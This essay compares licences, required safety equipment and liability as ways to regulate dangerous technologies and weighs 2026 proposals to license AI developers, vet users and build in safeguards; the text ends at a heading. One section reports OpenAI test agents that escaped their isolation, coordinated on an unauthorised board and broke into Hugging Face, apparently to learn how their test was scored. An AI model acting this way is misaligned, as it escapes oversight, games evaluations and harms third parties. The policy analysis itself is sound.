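# Licences and mandatory safety equipment as ways to regulate dangerous technology, and whether they suit advanced AI

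## What licences and required safety equipment do

A licence is official permission, given in advance and revocable, to own, make or use something when doing so would otherwise be unlawful. Mandatory safety equipment is a feature that the law requires a product to have, such as the safety valve on a boiler or the seat belt in a car. Governments use some mixture of the two to regulate many useful but dangerous things, including guns, cars, aircraft, nuclear reactors and laboratory stocks of deadly pathogens. Legislators now face the practical question of whether the same tools suit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, no statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model, but as of December 2026 the federal government in practice clears some models before release.

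Licences and required safety equipment both take effect before anyone gets hurt. The main alternative is liability, which leaves people free to act but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Most countries apply all three to cars, so cars are a convenient example of how they differ.

### Where the law meets the car

Traffic law regulates drivers, vehicles, how vehicles are used and what happens after a crash. Drivers need a licence, which usually requires supervised practice and a test. Vehicles have to meet safety standards and carry certain equipment. Speed limits and drink-driving laws govern use, and they apply even when the driver is licensed and the car meets the standards. After a crash, liability law determines who pays, and compulsory insurance makes it more likely that they can.

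These controls prevent different failures. A driver who passed the test can still crash when a brake hose bursts, and a drunk driver can crash a car with sound brakes. The controls can also substitute for one another. A device that caps a car's speed does roughly the same job as a speed limit enforced by police patrols. A proposal to "license" a technology is therefore hard to judge until its author specifies the point at which the licence would apply.

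Countries differ most in how they regulate the vehicle. The European Union usually requires type approval, in which an authority clears a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. This is a form of product approval, the official clearance of a design or model before sale or release. Aviation authorities do the same for aircraft. In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) that it does not approve vehicle types or certify vehicles. Makers certify the safety of their own cars, and the law requires them to use "reasonable care" in doing so. US safety standards cover whole vehicles and separate items such as tyres, brake hoses, window glass and child seats. According to NHTSA, the first standard to take effect was for seat belt assemblies, on 1 March 1967.

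Under self-certification, the state still has a lot to do after the maker certifies its product. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, and a maker that discovers a safety defect must notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy.

American law barely screens who may build cars. A maker must send NHTSA its name and a description of its products no later than 30 days after production begins, and a foreign maker must also appoint a US resident to receive legal papers. Replica cars, which copy models at least 25 years old, are an exception. The law exempts them from the vehicle safety standards and instead requires each maker to get NHTSA's approval and build no more than 325 a year.

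### The life of a licence

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. Its definition of "licensing" covers granting, renewing, amending, suspending and revoking a licence. A licence therefore creates a continuing relationship between the regulator and the holder, and most of its force comes after it is issued, when the regulator can still change or withdraw it.

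A licensing regime begins with a trigger, the legal definition that decides who needs permission. A trigger can be based on an object, an activity or a quantity. Equipment rules have triggers too. US vehicle safety law applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads, so NHTSA does not regulate dirt bikes or race cars, regardless of their speed. A trigger needs to be wide enough to cover dangerous conduct, but not so wide that the agency is overwhelmed with harmless cases.

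The applicant for a licence must then show that they are fit to proceed, whereas ordinarily the state must show that someone has done wrong. A driver does this by passing a test, but the evidence for a complicated machine may be a long written argument. Smith, in *Developing Danger*, proposes that developers of safety-critical technologies such as automated vehicles should publish a "safety case", a documented argument that the product is reasonably safe, covering its design, its testing and how the company will monitor it after sale. The agency and outsiders would comment, and the developer would answer in public. If the agency found the case reasonable, the developer would certify that the product adheres to it and could then sell the product. The proposal draws on both European approval and American self-certification, and the regulator would not have to write a detailed standard for a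 technology that its staff may not yet understand.

Licensing rules differ in how much discretion they give officials. Under a shall-issue rule, a term from American gun law, the authority must grant a licence to anyone who meets fixed criteria. Under a may-issue rule, an official decides whether to grant the licence, and can refuse an applicant who meets every criterion but is still alarming. This discretion also leaves more room for favouritism.

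A licence usually comes with conditions. A driver may have to wear glasses, and an explosives dealer may have to store explosives in a particular way. An authority can combine the two tools by making safety equipment a condition of the licence. Regulators then need inspections to tell whether the holder still complies, because the licence alone is evidence only that the holder met the requirements when tested.

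Renewal requirements make agencies review licence holders periodically. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is still considering a timely renewal application. This protects businesses from losing their licences because of agency delays, but it also means that a holder the agency has doubts about keeps its licence until the agency decides.

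Suspending a licence withdraws permission for a time, while revoking it ends that permission. The same Act normally requires an agency to give the licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before doing either. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gives explosives licence holders 15 days from receipt of a notice to respond, under its rule on *Opportunity for compliance*. That is reasonable for a badly kept storeroom, but if a hazard could spread in hours, an agency would almost always need to use one of the exceptions to act in time.

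A licence in the strict sense gives an authority the power to refuse permission in advance. This power makes a licence more intrusive than three weaker instruments that people often call by the same name, and it is most of what supporters of licences want from them. Registration puts a person or an object on a list without the authority judging either. Certification is a statement, by the maker or an outside body, that something meets a standard. Disclosure obliges a firm to report or publish information. The maker of a new American car is subject to all three. It identifies itself to NHTSA, certifies the car, and must report any safety defect it later finds, but no official has to approve the car's safety before it goes on sale.

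### Telling people what to do, or what to achieve

A rule on safety equipment can be a design standard, which specifies the equipment, or a performance standard, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the maker. A design standard for cars might require a seat belt of a certain width, anchored at certain points. A performance standard might instead limit the force on a dummy's chest in a crash at a given speed, which a maker could achieve with belts, airbags or a new invention.

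Real rules mix requirements about means with requirements about ends. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, follows the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and two co-authors in treating these as end points of a spectrum of how much discretion the regulated firm has. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese adds a second dimension, whether a rule targets one contributor to the problem (narrow) or the whole problem (broad), which gives four families of rules. A narrow rule about means is prescriptive, such as an order to put up a warning sign in set colours. A narrow rule about ends is a performance standard. A broad rule about means, which Coglianese calls "management-based", typically requires the firm to analyse its own risks and run a plan for controlling them. A broad rule about ends is a general duty not to cause harm, and this family includes liability.

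American policy has long favoured performance standards. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, presidential orders since the early 1990s have required agencies to specify objectives rather than methods where feasible, so that firms can find the cheapest way to comply. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, accepts that such standards have advantages in theory but urges regulators to consider first how they would enforce them and what unintended consequences might follow.

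A performance standard is hard to enforce without a suitable test. An inspector can see that a seat belt is missing, but it takes a crash test to show that a car puts too much force on an occupant's chest. Testing is even harder for novel products. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that its test procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing, and that makers need not design a vehicle so that those procedures can be run on it. A company can therefore lawfully certify an unusual car that the agency cannot test in its standard way. A design standard avoids this problem, but it locks in the technology it was written for, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes every few months.

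### When rules in advance beat liability afterwards

Licences and equipment rules cost money and cause delay even when nothing would have gone wrong. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) gives the standard economic explanation for using them anyway, rather than letting people act and suing those who are careless.

Liability takes two basic forms. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays for harm only if they took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, they pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. American law also holds commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products (Institute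 for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2025).

In the ideal case, liability works without a regulator. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm that always pays in full bears the same expected cost, so it chooses that level of care out of self-interest, and the court needs to observe only the harm.

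Shavell names four considerations that decide how far reality departs from this.

The first factor on Shavell's list is who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows its own operations better than an official does, and liability lets the firm decide what precautions to take. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But a public body may have research or intelligence that no single company has, and if firms underestimate a danger, the threat of a lawsuit will not make them careful enough.

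A court cannot collect more than the injurer owns. A firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for, which lawyers call judgment-proof, therefore has too little reason to prevent that damage.

Victims may also fail to sue, either because they don't know who hurt them or because the harm is spread across so many people that no one finds a case worth bringing. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages, for example by doubling the award if injurers pay only half the time. But this fails once the larger award exceeds the firm's assets.

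The last item is administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in overhead for every dollar a victim receives. But society bears that cost only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check everybody. Shavell (2012) argues that the negligence rule therefore inherently saves on enforcement. If each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of an accident, an inspector must visit all hundred, while a court can expect to examine only one and can do so thoroughly.

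Knowledge and administrative cost thus tend to favour liability. The other two considerations, that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes and that it may never be sued, favour rules in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines these two weaknesses of liability in one expression. The firm minimises *x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *x* is its spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm, *y* is the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the last two. Whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, the firm's expected liability is less than the expected harm.

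Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The firm can't lose more than its assets, so its expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, even if victims are certain to sue and win. A precaution costing $50 million would remove the risk. It would leave society $50 million better off, but the firm would spend $50 million to save $10 million, so it skips the precaution.

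Harsher courts would not change the firm's decision. A finding of negligence or an award of punitive damages could still take only its $1 billion in assets, and it would need $5 billion before liability alone made the precaution break even. The firm would not willingly insure the whole risk either, because most of the fair premium of $100 million would cover losses it would never have to pay. A law requiring it to buy full cover could help if the insurer could see whether the firm had taken the precaution and priced the policy to match.

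A regulator could instead make the precaution a condition of a licence, which works if the regulator chooses the right precaution. If the same $50 million measure cut the risk by only a third, it would prevent about $33 million of expected harm, less than it cost.

Regulation and liability can also work together. In Shavell's model, when liability is only moderately weakened, the best policy combines the two. The required standard is then lower than regulation alone would need, because fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the minimum. When firms' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, liability adds nothing and the best policy is regulation alone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that where innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, fear of litigation can deter useful activity. In those cases, they say, complying with safety standards set in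 advance should reduce a firm's liability or sometimes eliminate it. The designers of any licensing scheme have to decide whether a licence should also protect its holder from liability.

Negligence also gives a firm that takes due care no reason to do less of a risky activity, because the firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell mentions research and development as conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. A licence can limit the scale of an activity directly, as with the 325 replica cars.

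By Smith's test, the case for licensing is strongest where a failure would "substantially, irreversibly, and noncompensably imperil the safety of nonusers". This fits the analysis well, because liability does a poor job of pricing harm that nobody can compensate, and people who never used the product had no chance to refuse the risk.

### The same points of control for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. Developers train these models through repeated calculation on specialised chips. Lawmakers could base legal duties on the amount of calculation by setting a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the duties apply. One advantage is that developers can estimate this number before training starts. However, it is only an indirect measure of danger, much as engine size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a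 car will be.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as its size. Some companies keep a model on their own computers and let customers send it requests, so they can still add a filter or close an account. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The comparison between AI and cars only partly holds. Car law offers little guidance on controlling hardware, for which controls on explosives or reactor fuel are a closer comparison. An AI model that carries out long tasks by itself also takes over part of the driver's role. Rules on use and liability for harm can apply alongside any of the controls below.

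| Point of control | Nearest counterpart | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Carmaker | Developer licensing: permission to train or release models above a compute threshold |
| Model | Vehicle | Product approval before release, or built-in safeguards such as a misuse filter |
| User | Driver | User vetting: a check on who someone is, and why they need it, before access to a dangerous capability |
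| Hardware | Explosives or reactor fuel | Registration of large chip stocks, or a licence to buy, export or operate them |

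## The case for licensing AI developers

A company whose AI model helped someone spread a lethal virus could not pay for the damage, and no court could undo it. Supporters of developer licensing therefore want a public authority that can stop a dangerous model before it does harm. The authority would regulate the few companies that train frontier models, not ordinary users. Some of the most detailed proposals come from those companies, and critics suspect them of wanting rules that keep rivals out.

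### Why supporters start with the developer

Supporters of licensing worry most about irreversible harm. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal aimed mainly at US federal law that covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose these because it thinks that the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and that frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared current models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people when badly designed or operated. He added that later models might be more like nuclear material that could go into a weapon, and might need stricter rules.

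Striking recent evidence of what AI models can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. A model first completed one of these simulations in April 2026, against a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AFP reported in Geo News' *OpenAI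 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard.

These results do not show that a customer could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the test without safeguards is still part of the argument for regulating developers, because the trained model has the capability and the developer decides which safeguards to apply when customers use it. Someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without the developer's filters.

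Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this point more generally. Whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. Whether people keep control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. A car owner can take the car to a mechanic, but an AI company's customers have no access to the training process and usually can't inspect the model.

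There are also few developers to supervise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expects its proposed rules to cover only a handful of well-funded companies. Shavell lists the cost of checking everybody as a drawback of regulation. That cost matters less here than it would for drivers or gun owners, because the state wouldn't need to conduct millions of examinations, although each one could still be expensive.

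### Why not leave it to the companies?

Supporters doubt that companies will be careful enough while they are competing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety. Out of caution, Anthropic has since postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

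Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Reuters (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If the law made every frontier company wait, a cautious company would fall less far behind its competitors.

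David Karpf, a critic of Amodei, reaches a similar conclusion in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concerns did not stop Anthropic from going ahead with its stock market listing. Amodei had compared Anthropic's voluntary outside monitors to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

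Caution does not always put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates tell them so. Anthropic's six-week delay also shows that a company can slow down voluntarily. But acting alone may not achieve much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. A 60-to-90-day wait that applied to every model improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

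A US law would not slow Chinese developers, so it would solve the problem of competition only within the US. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and wants both export controls on chips and coordination with China. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and that an international agreement is probably necessary.

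### The licences proposed in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape human control, and independent experts would check that they complied.

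Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican on that subcommittee, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It proposed that an independent oversight body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies, and the senators also wanted victims to be able to sue. The short framework did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be for the body to refuse a licence.

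Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues gave the fullest early argument for this kind of regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identified three features of frontier models that make ordinary regulation difficult. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests. Models can also spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. The group, which included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and find a way to enforce the standards.

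Licensing was the strongest enforcement option that Anderljung and colleagues considered. A government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They thought a deployment licence had closer precedents in other industries than a development licence did. They wrote that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. Much of the present debate is about whether models have since become dangerous enough to meet that condition.

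Amodei thinks they have. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for binding rules, which might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic instead backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices. Evidence from 2026 changed his mind, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

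### What the 2026 proposals would let a government stop

Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for the four risks, publish a safety framework, and report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would have to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

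Each developer would also have to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report, examine the company's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agrees with the company's conclusions. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

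Anthropic then sets out options for blocking unsafe models. In the most detailed one, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations: the developer had not published the required reports, its evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

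Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must be certified before they are sold. But under Anthropic's framework, a developer would not need permission to release a model, and the framework does not require the outside review to finish before release. The only licence Anthropic discusses is for the evaluators.

Amodei's five principles of November 2026 go further:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
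- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

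In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the investor and newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) says that the testing and capability rules together come close to "a license to train". That seems right, because an agency that can stop a company from training a model has the main power of a licensing authority, even if the company does not have to apply for a certificate.

The hard part would be deciding when to use that power. Amodei asks for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but expects the judgements to be disputed under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would still rather the government made those judgements than leave them to the companies. Lifland also prefers to cap the computing power companies devote to AI research, while Amodei favours thresholds based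 on capability because they reward companies for making models safer.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the government much less power than Altman had suggested three years earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

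OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that CAISI first needs money, expertise and credibility, and that several sources of evaluation are better than a single gatekeeper. The deadline also protects companies from an agency that delays a release by doing nothing. But a developer that disagreed with CAISI could release the model anyway, so the scheme is a form of compulsory disclosure. It addresses ignorance about a model's risks much better than it addresses competitive pressure. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on the most capable systems, but Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government in enforcing them.

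ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is closer to bank supervision. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like Anthropic, ARI expects the government to revise its threshold as training becomes more efficient. Developers would write safety frameworks for five areas:

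- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The important difference from Anthropic's plan is that the government would set minimum standards for these frameworks, and its own examiners would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The framework would have to specify the conditions for stopping development or deployment. ARI says development or deployment should halt while a company and the government's examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

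Named senior officials could order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release in response to dangers that the standards had not foreseen. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI proposes this to replace current practice, in which it says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

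None of these organisations wants compliance to give developers general immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic and ARI reject any safe harbour, while OpenAI opposes a "blanket" one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability without weakening it. This fits Shavell's case for combining regulation and liability.

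| Proposal | What it controls | When | Test | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | AI work above a level of capability | Before the work, with later revocation | Safety standards and dangerous-capability tests | A new federal agency |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | When the company seeks or holds a licence | Risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | An independent oversight body |
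| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Wide deployment, possibly development | Before release, possibly before training | Safety standards and risk assessments | A licensing authority |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Deployment of covered models | After a violation | Four listed violations | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Public release of the most capable models | Before release | CAISI evaluation | Nobody outside the company |
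| ARI, August 2026 | Developers' safety frameworks and conduct | Throughout development and use | Federal minimum standards | The government, with court review of emergency orders |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | At each stage | Outside tests and capability thresholds | A government agency |

### China's filing system

China has the closest existing equivalent to a licence for AI services. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This category includes most public chatbots. Chinese law treats this as a filing rather than a permit, but in practice a provider cannot launch until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China,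 accepts the filing, which it can refuse to do.

The test mostly covers what a model writes. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 from it, and the model must answer 90% of those acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

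China's regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a government can examine AI services before launch without stopping an industry. But this is weak evidence that an examiner could recognise a model capable of a major cyberattack, because checking answers for forbidden content is much easier. Much of the system also exists to support censorship, which most Western supporters of licensing would not want to copy.

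The Chinese rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and monitoring risks more closely, but they do not require a permit to train a model.

### Why a check before release may come too late

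In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack that lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026),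 the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

The agents did this while working inside OpenAI, so a rule that applied only at public release, such as OpenAI's proposed evaluation or China's filing system, would not have covered this use. ARI gives a similar reason for including internal use in its plan: models can become dangerously capable inside a company before the public can use them.

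Even a licence for internal use could have come too late if the regulator based its decision on test results, because the break-in happened during a test. Conditions on how OpenAI ran its tests would have been more likely to prevent it. A regulator could require a company to cut test systems off from the internet, monitor communication between agents, and have someone on duty with the authority to shut a test down. These conditions would apply to the developer before it tested any model, much as a laboratory needs approved containment before working with a dangerous pathogen.

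This is a strong argument for licensing the developer as well as approving its models. Licensing would also involve the government much more deeply in companies' daily work, probably through embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes. One incident at one company is not enough to establish how often containment fails, and liability might have been enough in this case, since the victim was easy to identify and OpenAI could probably afford to compensate it. Supporters of licensing fear the same failure in a hospital network or a power grid, where compensation might come too late for the people harmed.

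## The case for vetting users and building in safeguards

Licensing developers would not determine who may use a finished model, or for what. Another approach is to keep the ordinary product on general sale, require it to have safeguards, and restrict its most dangerous functions to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Anthropic adopted a voluntary version of this in 2026. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it made its model Claude Fable 5 widely available but blocked hacking work that could help attackers as well as defenders. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer of these restrictions, to a small group of organisations that secure important software.

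Most people who use an AI model never need it to break into a computer. Checking the few who do takes much less work than checking everybody, and those few have the most reason to accept the checks. Defenders need this function too, which is a reason to keep it even though removing it would be simpler. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix weaknesses before criminals got models of similar ability.

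Governments already control some germs and chemicals in roughly this way.

### How the United States controls dangerous germs

The US select agent programme covers pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Two agencies run it together, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). A university that wants to work with anthrax has to satisfy them about its premises as well as its people:

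1. The university registers, listing the agents, the rooms and an official who answers for compliance.
2. The FBI runs a security risk assessment on each person who will have access, checking fingerprints, criminal records and other databases.
3. Staff train before they start work and take refresher courses afterwards.
4. The laboratory installs containment equipment suited to the germ, such as sealed cabinets and filtered ventilation, and writes plans for safety, security and emergencies.
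5. Government inspectors visit, and can stop some or all of the work if they find an immediate threat.

The university also needs approval each time it receives a listed agent from another laboratory. The programme combines a licence for the institution, vetting for the individual and mandatory safety equipment for the room.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active risk assessments for individuals and denied access to 18 people. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the material missing in the ninth was recovered. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness or spread outside a laboratory.

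That is a good record, but we can't tell from it how many attacks the programme prevented. The regulator also depends heavily on laboratories to report their own mistakes. In one of the worst, described in Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018), a US Defense Department laboratory accidentally shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years before the department discovered the problem in May 2015. Background checks on the staff would not have caught this, because nobody intended any harm.

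The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found weaknesses in the oversight. Its report *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because both CDC and APHIS have laboratories of their own. Some experts feared that inspections were missing the riskiest work, partly because the programme had never formally assessed which work was riskiest. In 2016, GAO had found no consistent written criteria for handling incidents.

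The agencies have since carried out all 11 of the 2017 recommendations. CDC and APHIS now lead the inspections of each other's laboratories, and the programme schedules inspections partly by risk. Great Britain went further and gave inspections to an independent health and safety agency.

The programme also holds back research. A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, recorded concerns that expensive and complicated compliance could discourage legitimate work. The number of registered laboratories fell from 276 at the time of GAO's 2017 audit to 230 in 2024, but those totals alone do not show that regulation caused any of the decline.

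### Europe's licence for explosives precursors

Very few people need anthrax, but many explosives precursors, the chemicals that can be used to make a bomb, have everyday uses, which makes them harder to regulate. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is an ingredient of hair bleach and disinfectant.

Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, restricts public access to hydrogen peroxide, an explosives precursor, according to its concentration. Anyone in the European Union may buy it at concentrations up to 12%. Between 12% and 35%, each country chooses whether to ban sales to the public or require a licence. Above 35%, members of the public may not have it. For some other precursors, the regulation allows no licences for the public.

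An applicant for a licence has to show a legitimate need. The authority considers whether a weaker product would work, how the applicant would store the chemical, and the applicant's background, including any criminal record. It must refuse the licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the use is legitimate. A licence lasts no more than three years, and the seller checks it at each sale.

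Businesses and farmers do not need this licence. Instead, the seller asks who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for, and must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. So shops and online marketplaces do much of the screening of buyers, as AI companies do for users of their models.

The European Commission reviewed an earlier version of the rule in 2017 and found that precursors had become less available to the public, partly because some retailers had stopped selling them, and that sellers were reporting more suspicious transactions. But the Commission was assessing its own policy, and an increase in reports does not show that attacks were prevented. The earlier rule was also in force when bombers using home-made explosives killed 32 people in Brussels in March 2016.

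The Commission later concluded that the controls were too loose. The old rule had let countries simply register buyers, which gave investigators a record but did not stop anyone from buying. The 2019 rule that replaced it removed that option, required criminal record checks and spelled out the duties of online marketplaces.

### An "AI driver's licence"

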